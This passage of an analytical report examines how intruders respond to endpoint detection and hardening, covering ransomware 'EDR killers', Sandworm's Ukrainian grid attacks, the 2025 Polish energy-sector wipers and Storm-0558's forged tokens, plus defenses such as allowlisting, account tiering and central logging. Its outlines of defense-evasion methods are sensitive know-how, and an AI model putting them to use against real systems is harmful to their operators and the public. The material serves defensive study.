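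In Verizon's data, the share of breaches involving users' own devices fell from 8% to slightly under 5% while the share involving network devices rose. The reclassification does not explain the fall, because it moved cases out of the server category. Attackers moving from protected to unprotected machines would produce this pattern, but so would a new wave of attacks on network devices added to the old ones. The figures cannot show which happened, because they do not follow the same attackers from one year to the next.

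EDR therefore probably influenced where BRICKSTORM's operators stayed more than how they got in. Exposure and simple flaws are enough to explain why attackers enter through edge devices, while the lack of monitoring gives them a good reason to leave malware there for a year. Testing this would require records of the same group at victims with and without EDR on their servers. If the group kept its malware on appliances at both, it was following a general habit, perhaps learned from better-protected targets. If it used the Windows version where EDR was absent, that would be strong evidence that EDR had pushed it onto appliances elsewhere.

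## Ransomware crews answer endpoint defenses with speed and sabotage

BRICKSTORM's operators kept their malware off machines that run EDR. Ransomware crews encounter EDR on the computers they want to lock, and many try to disable it. They are the main counterexample to the claim that hardening pushes attackers toward stealth, because disabling a security product is a direct response to it and is often conspicuous.

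### A crime that has to announce itself

Much ransomware is the work of two groups, operators and affiliates. *EDR killers explained*, a study by the Slovak security company ESET, describes operators who write the encryptor (the program that locks the victim's files), hold the decryption keys and run a website for leaking stolen data. Affiliates rent these services for a monthly fee or a share of the ransom, typically 5–20%, and they break into the networks, steal the data and run the encryptor.

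Ransomware crews have to tell victims about the attack to collect a ransom. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), 44% of ransomware victims first learned of the breach from the attackers, 41% found it themselves, and 15% heard from another outside party. Across all of Mandiant's investigations, only 14% of victims first heard from the attackers. Some of the ransomware victims who found the breach themselves may have noticed only when their files stopped opening, so the 41% doesn't measure how many caught the intruders before encryption.

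A crew therefore needs to stay hidden only until it has copied the data and locked the files, after which it wants the victim to notice.

### Switching off EDR

An encryptor is hard to disguise because it changes many files quickly. Ransomware crews also release new versions often and would have to disguise each one. ESET rarely sees them try, although good methods exist. Instead, they run a separate tool, called an EDR killer, just before the encryptor.

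ESET tracks almost 90 EDR killers. More than half install a legitimate driver that has a security flaw. A driver can run at the deepest level of Windows, so an attacker who exploits the flaw can stop security software that normally protects itself. Other EDR killers misuse programs made for removing hidden malware, or leave the EDR running but cut it off from the server that collects its alerts. An affiliate who can't write an EDR killer can adapt published demonstration code or buy one for hundreds to thousands of dollars. Some affiliates get one from their gang. ESET (2026) reported in June that the Gentlemen gang supplies its affiliates with a suite of them.

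There is little doubt about what caused this, because EDR killers would have no purpose if EDR did not exist.

Cisco Talos' *2024 Year in Review* (2025) reports that attackers removed security software in 48% of the ransomware cases Talos investigated, tried and failed in 4%, and did not try in 31%. Talos could not determine what happened in the other 17%. Where the outcome was known, about 92% of attempts succeeded. The review says attackers succeeded "nearly 50% of the time", but Talos seems to have calculated that figure from all cases, including those with no attempt.

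The true success rate is probably lower than 92%, because companies whose EDR survived the attempt and stopped the attack had less reason to call in Talos. Many victims had also left their security products in "audit-only" mode, which raises alerts but blocks nothing.

Talos recorded whether the removal worked, not whether anyone noticed it. A product may send an alert before it stops, and a computer that suddenly stops reporting can also alert defenders. ESET has seen one gang, Warlock, try dozens of EDR killers in a single intrusion to find one that worked, and each attempt gave the defenders another chance to notice.

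But the warning comes late. According to ESET, an affiliate who loads a flawed driver usually has high privileges already and is seconds away from running the encryptor. If defenders block one tool, the affiliate tries another. Some defenders may get no warning. Cisco Talos' *From the field to the report and back again* advises organizations to check whether their EDR raises an alert when someone disables it.

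Crews can also sabotage defenses quietly. Huntress' *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) says that groups such as Akira, Medusa and DragonForce study a victim's security products from the start of an attack, then change settings, suppress logging, or exempt certain programs and folders from scanning. Often they want only to blind defenders long enough to steal passwords and prepare the encryption. A new exemption is less conspicuous than a product that stops working, because it could easily pass for an administrator fixing a false alarm.

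### Hypervisors and backups

Other crews attack virtualization hosts (hypervisors), which EDR often does not cover. A host stores each virtual machine's disk as files, so an attacker who controls the host can shut down all its virtual machines and encrypt their files together. EDR inside the virtual machines can't intervene because it shuts down with them. BRICKSTORM's operators used the same gap to copy servers unobserved, whereas a ransomware crew takes every server offline, which staff will soon notice.

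Kutscher reports that in 2025 ransomware groups also systematically attacked backups and the systems that control logins. In one case described in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the attackers took over the servers that managed the victim's backups and wiped millions of backup objects from cloud storage. In other cases, they changed the passwords of privileged accounts so that defenders could not use their emergency logins.

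Ransomware crews try to destroy backups because a victim who can restore the files has less reason to pay. This does nothing to hide the attack. Better backups also seem to have encouraged data theft, which restoring files cannot undo. Huntress (2026) says that as more organizations adopted better backups, crews relied less on immediate encryption and more on stealing data they could sell or use for extortion.

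Better backups may therefore have pushed some crews toward destruction and others toward theft, which is quieter. Both explanations are plausible, but neither Mandiant nor Huntress tracks the same crews before and after their victims improved their backups.

### How fast the crews move

In some attacks, one group breaks in and then hands its access to another. Mandiant found that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The group that breaks in used to sell its access on underground markets, but now it often installs the second group's malware during the original infection, perhaps after tricking someone with a malicious advertisement or a fake browser update.

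The 22 seconds measure how soon the second group could act, not how long an attack lasts. Help Net Security reports that hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. In one of these, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. The change still hurts defenders, because a security team that cleaned up a minor infection within a few hours could once have removed the access before anyone bought it. But it is weak evidence that criminals are reacting to EDR, since skipping the market would save them time and trouble anyway.

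Huntress, however, found that the average time from entry to ransomware rose from 17 hours in 2024 to 20 hours in 2025, which it attributes to more stealth, more data theft and slower hand-offs. The slower hand-offs seem to contradict Mandiant's account, but Huntress infers them from long pauses in the attackers' activity. Mandiant notes that access installed in advance lets the second group begin whenever it likes, so the pause may now come after the hand-off instead of before it.

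Averages also hide large differences between crews. IT Security Guru (2026) reports Huntress's figure of 6.58 hours for Akira, the most active group. In one Akira attack that Huntress describes, Windows Defender detected the ransomware running about two hours after the first suspicious administrator login, and Huntress then isolated machines across the network.

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) found that attackers of all kinds first tried to reach Active Directory a median of 3.4 hours after getting in, much sooner than a year earlier, and that 88% of ransomware ran outside business hours. Nights and weekends make up about 70% of the week, so attackers do prefer them, but less strongly than the 88% figure suggests. Sophos suggests that the pressure to outrun defenders may make attackers noisier than they would like. That would support Bejtlich's view that a watched intruder makes mistakes,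 but Sophos did not measure noise.

The figures show that ransomware crews are fast, but don't clearly show that they are getting faster. Even 20 hours leaves time for a defender who acts on an alert. Anvilogic, summarizing Talos research on attacks stopped before encryption, reports that calling in responders quickly was decisive in 32% of cases, acting immediately on alerts in another 32%, and security restrictions in only 9%. The last figure probably understates what restrictions do, because a company whose restrictions stopped an attack at the outset would have no reason to call Talos. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) reports that incidents resembling the early stages of ransomware made up 18% of Talos' cases that quarter and that none reached encryption, which Talos credits to its own quick response.

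### Built-in tools without the patience

Ransomware crews live off the land almost as heavily as Volt Typhoon did. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* lists remote desktop, PowerShell and PsExec as the crews' three most used tools, and reports that they used valid accounts at nearly every stage of their attacks. Across all the cybercrime Huntress observed in 2025, misuse of legitimate remote-management programs rose 277% and use of traditional hacking tools fell 53%.

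Several smaller crews adopted one of Volt Typhoon's methods, copying the directory database from a snapshot of the disk. Huntress says this method avoids many traditional forms of detection, and that the crews had previously relied on noisier ones, such as ntdsutil and Impacket. This is the best evidence here of criminals becoming quieter, because it compares the same groups before and after. But the change does not seem to have been general, since Sophos saw the use of Impacket rise 83% in the same year.

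Living off the land and patience are therefore separate traits. Built-in tools make each action harder to recognize, whether the intruder takes fifty actions in an evening or over a year. Volt Typhoon kept its stolen passwords up to date for years, while a ransomware crew needs its stolen passwords to work for only about a day.

### Lasting access and the cost of being noticed

Mandiant's investigators saw criminals and spies diverge in 2025, with criminals seeking immediate impact and spies seeking persistence. The median espionage intrusion in their data lasted 122 days. Both groups faced EDR, so its presence alone cannot explain why some intruders hid from it and others attacked it.

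One difference is whether the attacker's goal requires lasting access. A crew that needs less than a day can work faster or disable the defenders' monitoring, because it doesn't matter to the crew if they work out what happened by the next morning. An intruder who still has to be inside the network next year can't respond to better detection by finishing sooner. Disabling the EDR would help only briefly, since somebody would eventually ask why it had stopped.

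Being noticed also does less harm to a ransomware crew than to a spy. A spy who is discovered loses access and may also expose intrusions elsewhere, as Volt Typhoon did when investigations uncovered its zero-days. A crew caught early loses one victim among many. Talos reports that Qilin's leak site listed more than 40 victims in every month of 2025 except January. If a gang collapses, its affiliates can join another. LockBit fell from first place in Talos's 2024 ranking to 35th in 2025 under police pressure, and Talos thinks that Akira and Play gained from taking in affiliates of defunct groups.

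A ransomware crew has the most to lose from detection before it has stolen the data and locked the files, which is when crews use valid accounts and quiet exemptions. Once the encryptor is running, they have little left to lose by being detected.

Some data thieves are both quick and quiet. Sophos describes some who enter, copy what they want and leave without identifying themselves. They don't need lasting access, but they may gain from going unnoticed, since stolen passwords are worth less once the victim changes them. Some of these thieves may have been ordinary extortionists, because victims did not always tell Sophos about a ransom demand.

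Some ransomware crews are probably loud because they lack the skill to be stealthier. Espionage groups have a state behind them, while some ransomware affiliates can do little more than run a tool they bought. But lack of skill doesn't explain the market as a whole. ESET found sophisticated disguises in EDR killers and hardly any in encryptors, which suggests that criminals put effort into stealth only where it helps them. Crews can also profit from an attack that defenders interrupt. Sophos investigated cases in which a ransomware group failed to encrypt anything but had already taken the data.

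## Attacks on power systems in Ukraine and Poland

Volt Typhoon got into the control system of at least one American victim, but published accounts describe no disruption. Russian state groups have gone further, cutting off electricity in Ukraine and wrecking control equipment at Polish energy sites. Such sabotage necessarily reveals the intrusion, as encrypting files does in a ransomware attack. These cases show how long attackers can stay hidden before causing damage and whether defenders had a chance to stop them in that time.

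Sandworm, a group within Russia's military intelligence service (the GRU), carried out the Ukrainian attacks. Between 2015 and 2022 it tried several ways of opening circuit breakers, the switches that cut the power at a substation. It used its victims' own tools in 2015, and its latest known method used a program that came with the victim's control software. The latest method is therefore not clear evidence that the group was becoming stealthier.

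### The blackout of December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes of one another. About 225,000 customers lost electricity for several hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reconstructs the attack. It is a joint report by the security training institute SANS and E-ISAC, an information-sharing center for the American electricity industry.

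The attackers emailed the companies' office staff Word and Excel documents with macros that, if enabled, installed BlackEnergy 3, a program that gave the attackers remote access. They then stole credentials and used them to enter the control networks through the companies' VPNs, which apparently required only a password. They worked the control software as an operator would, using remote-access tools already on the networks. They opened breakers at more than 50 substations, according to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a program that studies early signs of attacks on operational technology (OT).

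The attackers therefore caused the blackout by living off the land. E-ISAC and SANS point out that neither BlackEnergy 3 nor KillDisk, which the attackers used to wipe machines, could have caused the outage. The malware helped the attackers get in and slowed the recovery. The attackers also ruined devices that connected the substations to the control network and scheduled backup power supplies to shut down. In one case they flooded a call center with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages. These actions were conspicuous, but the attackers no longer needed secrecy by then.

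The attackers prepared for far longer, possibly spending six months or more studying the networks. Nobody seems to have been continuously monitoring the control side. E-ISAC and SANS consider this long reconnaissance the attackers' strongest capability, above any of their tools. They say the attackers varied their tactics to match each company's defenses but used the same overall approach at all three. Any adaptation was therefore probably in the details.

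### Purpose-built malware in 2016 and April 2022

A second blackout followed in December 2016. This time the attackers reportedly used malware made to attack industrial control systems. ESET calls this malware Industroyer. US-CERT's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017), a US government alert, uses a different name for it and describes it as new and highly capable.

Sandworm also used built-in Windows tools in that attack, alongside custom malware for the grid equipment. MITRE's *Sandworm Team* records that the group used PowerShell scripts to evade defenses by running a password-stealing program in memory.

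In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers tried to black out part of Ukraine with Industroyer2, a new version of the malware. The target was a regional energy provider, according to CyOTE's *Industroyer2 and Wiper Malware Targeting Ukrainian Energy Provider 2022 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). In *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) note that Industroyer2 lacked the original's component for wiping machines, and that the 2022 attack had fewer separate disruptive parts than those of 2015 and 2016.

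### The October 2022 outage

Proska and colleagues investigated Sandworm's next known grid attack for Mandiant and published this timeline.

| Date in 2022 | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| June or earlier | Entered the office network by an unknown route and put a web shell on a server open to the internet |
| About a month later | Installed a program that relayed their traffic, disguised as a legitimate service |
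| July at the earliest | Gained access to the control system through the virtualization host it ran on |
| 23 September | Apparently finished a script that they later used in the attack |
| 10 October | Caused an unplanned power outage |
| 12 October | Ran CaddyWiper, a program that destroys data, across the office network |

The victim managed its substations with MicroSCADA, a control product now owned by Hitachi Energy. On 10 October, the attackers gave a list of instructions to a program that comes with MicroSCADA, and that program would have relayed them to the substations. Investigators never recovered the list, but Proska and colleagues believe the instructions probably opened circuit breakers.

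The victim was running an outdated version of MicroSCADA that accepted such instructions by default. The manufacturer had hardened the software in 2014, eight years before the attack, by turning this feature off by default. On a current version, the attackers would at least have had to find a way around that restriction.

Mandiant estimates that Sandworm may have developed the attack on the control system "in as little as two months", the time between the earliest likely access to that system, in July, and the date on the script. If the attackers gained access after July, they worked faster than that. But they may have practiced on their own copy of MicroSCADA beforehand, in which case the work took longer. They could also have forged the script's date. Even so, the estimate suggests that such an attack can take months rather than years.

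### Whether Sandworm was avoiding detection or saving time

Proska and colleagues put more weight on speed. They write that the built-in tools probably reduced the time and resources the attack needed, and they attribute the narrower attacks of 2022 to the faster pace of wartime operations. They also say that such tools are hard to detect, but in the grid attack they treat this as a consequence of the method, not as Sandworm's reason for choosing it. They do link living off the land to both speed and a lower chance of detection in the group's wider operations. They do not claim that Ukrainian defenses forced the change.

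Sandworm used custom malware in April and a built-in program in October. It may have changed methods because it concluded that malware was too easy to stop. But the targets differed, and the built-in program works only where the victim uses MicroSCADA, so the attackers may simply have used what they found on the network.

Their other behavior in October also fits poorly with a general move toward stealth. They brought in a web shell and a relay program, and two days after the outage they ran a wiper across the office network. The wiper did not touch the control system, even though they had removed traces of their activity there. Proska and colleagues suggest that different people or teams may have failed to coordinate.

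Saving time is therefore the better-supported explanation, with stealth as a likely benefit. Stealth helps mainly before the breakers open, because the power failure is obvious however the attacker causes it. Until then, a text file of instructions may attract less attention on a control server than an unfamiliar program would.

### Default passwords at Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson.

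At the farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect them to the grid. These are usually unstaffed, and the grid company monitors and controls them remotely. Each had a FortiGate appliance that served as both firewall and VPN gateway. Its login was open to the internet and required no second factor. By the day of the attack, the intruders had administrator rights on the appliances. CERT Polska could not establish how they got those rights, partly because the intruders reset every appliance to factory settings, which erased logs. Some of the appliances had gone unpatched for long periods, and companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites. Many of the networks were divided into segments, but the intruders controlled the appliance that kept the segments apart.

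Much of the equipment behind the firewall still had the manufacturer's default password. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto one make of controller, which made it restart endlessly, and deleted the files on another. They also reset communication devices and gave them new passwords and unreachable addresses to slow the repairs. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access that they might have interrupted generation too, although losing all 30 sites would not have destabilized the national grid.

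The operators' computers at the substations offer an unusually direct test of hardening, because the same attackers encountered both default and changed passwords in one operation. Where the installer had left a default password in place, they logged in without any sign of guessing and later ran a wiper called DynoWiper. Where the administrator's password was different, they tried to break it, failed, and did not damage the computer. The attackers were therefore noisier against the better-protected machines, since failed logins are easier to recognize as hostile than a successful one. Nobody seems to have acted on those failures in time, but the changed passwords protected the computers anyway.

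A device that resisted the attack may even have protected others. The attackers had automated at least part of the destruction and worked through each network in address order. If an attempt failed, they did not try the later addresses in that segment.

Other protections would have been less reliable. Some of the controllers could check that new firmware was genuine, but none had this feature turned on, and a flaw in the versions at these sites would have let an attacker bypass it anyway.

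### The same wiper at a large heat and power plant

The larger of the two plants supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Intruders had been in its network since about March 2025. They worked mostly during business hours, moved between machines using remote desktop, as the plant's own staff did, and took a particular interest in computers with "scada" in their names. Operators use SCADA software to supervise industrial equipment.

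They were less careful when they needed credentials. About a month after they reached the domain controller, the plant's EDR detected a probable attempt to steal passwords from a computer's memory. In late July they copied the whole directory database, and then the activity stopped for some months. CERT Polska could not confirm that the intruders who appeared late in the year were the same group, although their similar interest in industrial systems suggests it. The later intruders came in through VPN accounts without a second factor. They stole the database again and added a firewall rule that imitated the name of an institution already in the configuration, and they turned off logging for the traffic it allowed.

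On the morning of 29 December, the attackers used the network's central management settings to run DynoWiper on many computers at once. The antivirus software did not recognize the file, but the EDR product had placed canary files on the machines. These files exist only to trigger an alarm when a program changes them. When DynoWiper started overwriting files, the alarm let the EDR product stop it on more than 100 machines where it was already running. The attackers tried again the same day with a slightly altered version, which also failed.

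The copy of DynoWiper that destroyed data at a renewable energy site was essentially the same program. This is the closest the published cases come to comparing protected and unprotected systems in one operation. The comparison is imperfect because CERT Polska does not say what security software the substation computers had, and the attackers ran the wiper by hand there instead of distributing it centrally. But the outcomes differed greatly, and the EDR's records show how that difference came about.

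The attackers also started at least one server from a small Linux system of their own and overwrote parts of its disks. The EDR product could not block this, because software installed in Windows does not run when the server starts from another operating system. If the attackers did this because the wiper had failed, it would be displacement within a single day, but the report does not give the order of the two attempts.

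The attackers did not try to hide DynoWiper from antivirus software, and the report describes no attempt to disable the EDR first, a step many ransomware crews would have taken. After months of fairly careful work, they seem to have relied on speed and wide distribution, which the canary files were suited to stopping.

### A stopped turbine that looked like a contractor's mistake

The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The details of this attack were not public until August 2026, when CERT Polska published its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

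The attackers reached the plant from one of the wind farms. Both sites communicated with the grid company over a private mobile data network that the company managed. The network should have kept the sites apart, but its configuration let any connected device contact any other. From the wind farm's cellular router, the attackers found a controller at the plant that still had a default administrator password, and they went through that controller into the plant's control network.

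The attackers spent 11 days there. They tried and failed to log in to the plant's firewall, then failed again three days later. They scanned the network on a Sunday and connected to three industrial controllers on Christmas Day. These actions left records, and a failed login from a device that should only exchange data with the grid company would have been a strong warning to anyone looking for it.

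On 29 December the attackers stopped the controllers and locked them with passwords, which shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. At about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network, staff began restoring the equipment by resetting the controllers and reloading backups. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

Because maintenance was under way, the plant assumed that a contractor's engineers had caused the shutdown by mistake, and it reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. Without them, the shutdown might not have raised suspicion. Defenders will notice a physical effect but may not recognize it as an attack, especially in a plant where equipment also stops for ordinary reasons.

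The investigation took more than three months. The attackers had destroyed the controller they came through, and the staff's resets had erased more of the evidence. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could reconstruct the attackers' route only because one router ran older software that kept its event log through a factory reset.

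### Who attacked Poland

The attribution bears on whether a group that has long only spied can turn to sabotage. CERT Polska found that the servers and hijacked routers used in the attacks overlapped with those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The Hacker News (2026) reports that analysts link this group to Center 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). ESET instead attributed the attack to Sandworm with medium confidence, because DynoWiper resembled the group's earlier wipers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia’s Sandworm*. CERT Polska thought the resemblance too slight to settle the question. It also could not draw any conclusion about the attacker from the wiper used at the manufacturing company, a script with no distinctive features that was probably written mostly by a language model.

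The two findings may be compatible. European Pravda's *У Польщі вважають, що хакери розвідки РФ причетні до кібератак на енергооб’єкти* (2026) reports ESET's caution that other groups could have carried out other parts of the operation. In July 2026, Britain and EU member states attributed the attack to FSB Center 16, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. Several governments back this attribution, but it is not clear how much it rests on evidence beyond CERT Polska's.

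If the attribution is right, this was the group's first publicly described act of destruction. According to European Pravda, John Hultquist of Google told reporters that this would be an escalation from long-term espionage. It would also show that years of spying without sabotage are weak evidence that a group intends only to spy.

### Detection before the effect

In each of these attacks, the intruders had a quiet period in which defenders could have removed them without any physical consequences.

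| Attack | Access before the effect | Warning signs in that time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Possibly six months or more | None reported | About 225,000 customers without power for several hours |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | At least four months, including up to three in the control system | None reported | Unplanned power outage |
| Polish wind and solar farms | Three weeks at some sites | Changed settings, scans and login attempts | Grid companies lost contact with at least 30 sites |
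| Large Polish plant | About nine months, if one group was responsible | EDR alert at least five months ahead | EDR stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines, but a server lost data |
| Smaller Polish plant | 11 days | Failed logins and scans | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly |

The case of the large plant shows that detecting an intruder is not enough, because its EDR raised an alert months before the wiper ran and intruders were still able to return and prepare an attack. The report does not say whether staff missed the alert, misjudged it, or tried to remove the intruders and failed. An automatic defense saved the plant from worse damage at the last moment. Staff acting on the earlier alert would have had months to respond, rather than the seconds available to such a defense.

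If nothing can automatically block an attack's effect, the remaining protection is recovery. The Ukrainian companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation, and the smaller Polish plant had backups of its controllers' programs. Recovery limits the damage even if nobody noticed the intruder, but it also destroyed evidence at the Polish plant.

The published attacks probably make detection look less effective than it is. If defenders remove an intruder during preparation, nobody may ever learn that the intruder was planning sabotage, and the case will look like ordinary espionage. Because of this selection effect, these cases cannot show how often early detection prevents an attack.

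The attackers also chose when to end the quiet period. The script for the October 2022 outage was apparently ready 17 days before they used it. Proska and colleagues suggest that the attackers may have been waiting for a particular moment. The outage coincided with the start of missile strikes on several cities, including the victim's, but the investigators lacked the evidence to establish a link. The delay gave the defenders more time to find the intruders, though they couldn't know when the attack would come.

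## Logs and restrictions that exposed or limited quiet intruders

At the large Polish plant, an EDR alert came months before the attack, yet intruders returned. By contrast, alerts at the US State Department in June 2023 exposed a Chinese espionage group reading government email in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, which calls the group Storm-0558, blocked its access within two weeks. The intruders had put no malware on their victims' machines, and the mail service accepted them as the mailbox owners.

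### Forged logins to government email

The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board brought together officials and industry experts to review major incidents for the US government.

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that the person's browser presents as proof of the login. Microsoft signs its tokens with secret keys so that its services can check them. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key from 2016 and could forge tokens. These should have worked only for consumer email, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks they also worked for organizations' mailboxes. The group could get into almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. A second login factor would not have stopped the group, because a token stands for a login that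 has already succeeded.

The group used this access selectively. Microsoft believes the group weighed the information it wanted against the risk of detection. Even so, the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board counted 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims, who included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* gives 25 organizations, a figure from Microsoft's earlier account.

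The State Department collected the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to mailboxes. Its security staff had listed the applications that normally opened the department's mail and written rules that raised an alert when activity departed from that baseline. On 16 June, a day after analysts first noticed odd access to the mail systems, a rule nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" raised several alerts. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had produced false alarms before. The staff rated the event moderate but contacted Microsoft the same day. By 19 June they had established that an intruder had accessed six accounts, including those of people preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing.

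CISA later simulated the intrusion and concluded that Storm-0558 could not have avoided creating entries in this log. The service made an entry when someone opened mail, regardless of how they had gained access. Microsoft also kept the entries on its own systems, while Volt Typhoon's victims often kept their logs on servers that the intruders controlled and could clear.

The State Department noticed the intrusion without knowing that the intruders were using a stolen key. Even Microsoft assumed for the first ten days that they had infected a device or stolen a password.

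### What the other victims could not see

Microsoft supplied the MailItemsAccessed log only to customers with a premium license, which few if any of the other victims had. The license alone would probably not have been enough to expose the intruders. The Board heard that few organizations analyzed this very large log in detail, and the State Department had based its rules on three years of dealing with unusual mailbox access.

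The Commerce Department learned of its intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on the fuller logging, but it could not supply earlier records because it had never collected them for Commerce. It first reported that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, and logs it provided later showed access from 6 June. British victims had the same gap, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. The Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices on the mistaken theory that the intruders had stolen tokens from them.

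Microsoft's own records were incomplete too. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days, so the intrusion may have started before the published date of 15 May. By March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The Board recommended that cloud providers give customers logs of all access to their data at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. It also recommended keeping logs for systems that hold signing keys until at least two years after a key expires.

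After losing the key, Storm-0558 almost immediately tried phishing and other methods on the same mailboxes. This is clear displacement, and phishing was probably noisier because it gives the target a message to report. The group also kept trying to sign tokens with the old key. Microsoft's systems no longer used it, so any attempt to use it was hostile, which helped the company determine how far the group had reached.

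Storm-0558's servers may be another case of pressure making intruders easier to find. Microsoft told the Board that the group had previously used more sophisticated covert networks, and that it believed an earlier disruption had forced the group onto cruder ones. Volt Typhoon was developing a quieter relay method when the FBI dismantled its botnet, but Storm-0558 seems to have had no equally good replacement ready, although this rests on Microsoft's inference.

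### Why organizations miss quiet intruders

The February 2024 guide on living off the land from CISA and its partners describes the weaknesses that let such intruders go unnoticed. It draws on tests by the agencies' red teams and on investigations of real intrusions. Industrial Cyber's *Transnational cybersecurity agencies publish joint guidance on identifying, mitigating living-off-the-land techniques* reports that some of those intrusions were by Volt Typhoon. The guide does not count how often each weakness occurred, so it can't show which matters most.

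Several of the weaknesses are organizational. Security staff often work separately from administrators, so they cannot build a baseline of the administrators' normal behavior. In large organizations, investigating unusual activity may take several months, and the intruders extend their access in the meantime. CISA's red teams also saw managers keep insecure old systems for business reasons, giving too little weight to their own security teams' assessments.

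Other weaknesses come from how organizations set up their defenses. Some use EDR products without adjusting them to their network. The vendor may have assumed that built-in tools are safe, or administrators may have asked for exemptions, fearing that the product would block their work. Some organizations trust every internet address belonging to a large cloud company, although anyone can rent one, including an intruder. Vulnerability scanners and automated accounts also perform privileged, suspicious-looking actions all day, which trigger more alerts than analysts can handle unless someone has accounted for these actions beforehand.

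Buying another product would fix few of these problems. CISA says even well-run organizations struggle to distinguish an intruder's use of built-in tools from an administrator's. It does not call any of its recommendations foolproof and expects them to work mainly in combination.

### Restricting administrative tools

Application allowlisting allows only approved programs to run on a computer, and an organization can set different lists for different jobs. An accountant's computer then blocks the tools that administrators use, as well as programs brought in from outside. The remaining activity follows what CISA calls a narrow path that is easier to monitor. In the earlier base-rate example, cutting legitimate commands a hundredfold raised the share of alerts that were real from 1% to about half.

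CISA suggests treating remote-support software the same way. An organization that uses one such product and one spare can treat any other as suspicious, which would help against ransomware crews that install genuine remote-management programs. CISA also recommends defining exactly when automated accounts run, which machines they run from and which machines they act on. A backup program does much the same thing every night, so unusual activity from its account is easier to recognize than a change in a human administrator's habits.

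Administrators bear most of the burden. They lose convenient tools, and someone has to keep the lists up to date as software and jobs change. If an approved list blocks an urgent repair, people will press for an exception. Such exceptions can be too broad, like the ones for PsExec that CISA's red teams kept finding.

Even with allowlisting, an intruder can steal an administrator's login and use the approved tools as that administrator does. Volt Typhoon prepared for this by studying who its victims' administrators were and how staff normally behaved. Allowlisting on Windows computers also doesn't protect firewalls or virtualization hosts.

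### Making a stolen password open less

Phishing-resistant login requires something that a fake website cannot capture and reuse, such as a hardware key, so an intruder who has only a password can't log in. Intruders entered the Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015 and the large Polish plant in 2025 through VPN accounts that had no second factor.

A second factor does not stop intruders who have no need to log in normally. Volt Typhoon often entered through flaws in firewalls, and Storm-0558 forged the tokens that show a user has logged in. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), a guide written with agencies from four other countries, warns that some methods of keeping access to a Windows network also bypass a second factor. Automated accounts are vulnerable too, because they often have no second factor and more privileges than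 they need.

The Australian guide also recommends dividing accounts and machines into tiers. The top tier contains the domain controllers, the backup servers and the accounts that manage them. Those accounts never expose their passwords to machines in lower tiers, and no lower tier can control a higher one. An intruder who takes over an office computer therefore finds no domain administrator's password on it. One of Volt Typhoon's victims had stored such a password on its firewall, which let the intruders skip most of the work of reaching the domain controller.

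The Australian Signals Directorate says this arrangement makes some techniques impossible and pushes intruders toward "more complex and riskier techniques" that defenders are more likely to detect. That is close to officially endorsing the view that hardening makes intruders noisier. The view is plausible for intruders who stay within the Windows network, but BRICKSTORM's operators copied domain controllers from the underlying virtualization system, which was quieter than stealing passwords from running servers. An organization that leaves that system out of the top tier is still exposed to this method.

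Setting up the tiers takes a lot of work. Someone must first work out which accounts can control which others, and these relationships are so tangled that intruders sometimes understand a victim's directory better than the victim does. Administrators then need a separate account for each tier they manage, and those in the top tier should also have dedicated computers.

A technique called Kerberoasting shows why restrictions can be worth this effort. Any user of a Windows network can ask a domain controller for a ticket to a service, and the domain controller encrypts the ticket with the hash of the service account's password. An intruder can then guess the password offline. Ordinary users request tickets too, so the intruder's request leaves the same records as normal work. Defenders can look for an account that requests many tickets in a short time, but a patient intruder may request only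 one.

Alternatively, Windows can manage the service account's password, making it 120 characters long and changing it automatically. The intruder can still get the ticket but has no realistic chance of guessing the password, even if no one is reading the logs. Some software does not support managed passwords, and the Australian guide advises a password of at least 30 characters for that software's accounts.

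### Keeping logs out of an intruder's reach

An intruder who clears the log on a server removes only one copy if the organization also sends its logs to a protected central store, as CISA advises. A central store can also keep logs for longer, and investigators of the BRICKSTORM intrusions often lacked older logs.

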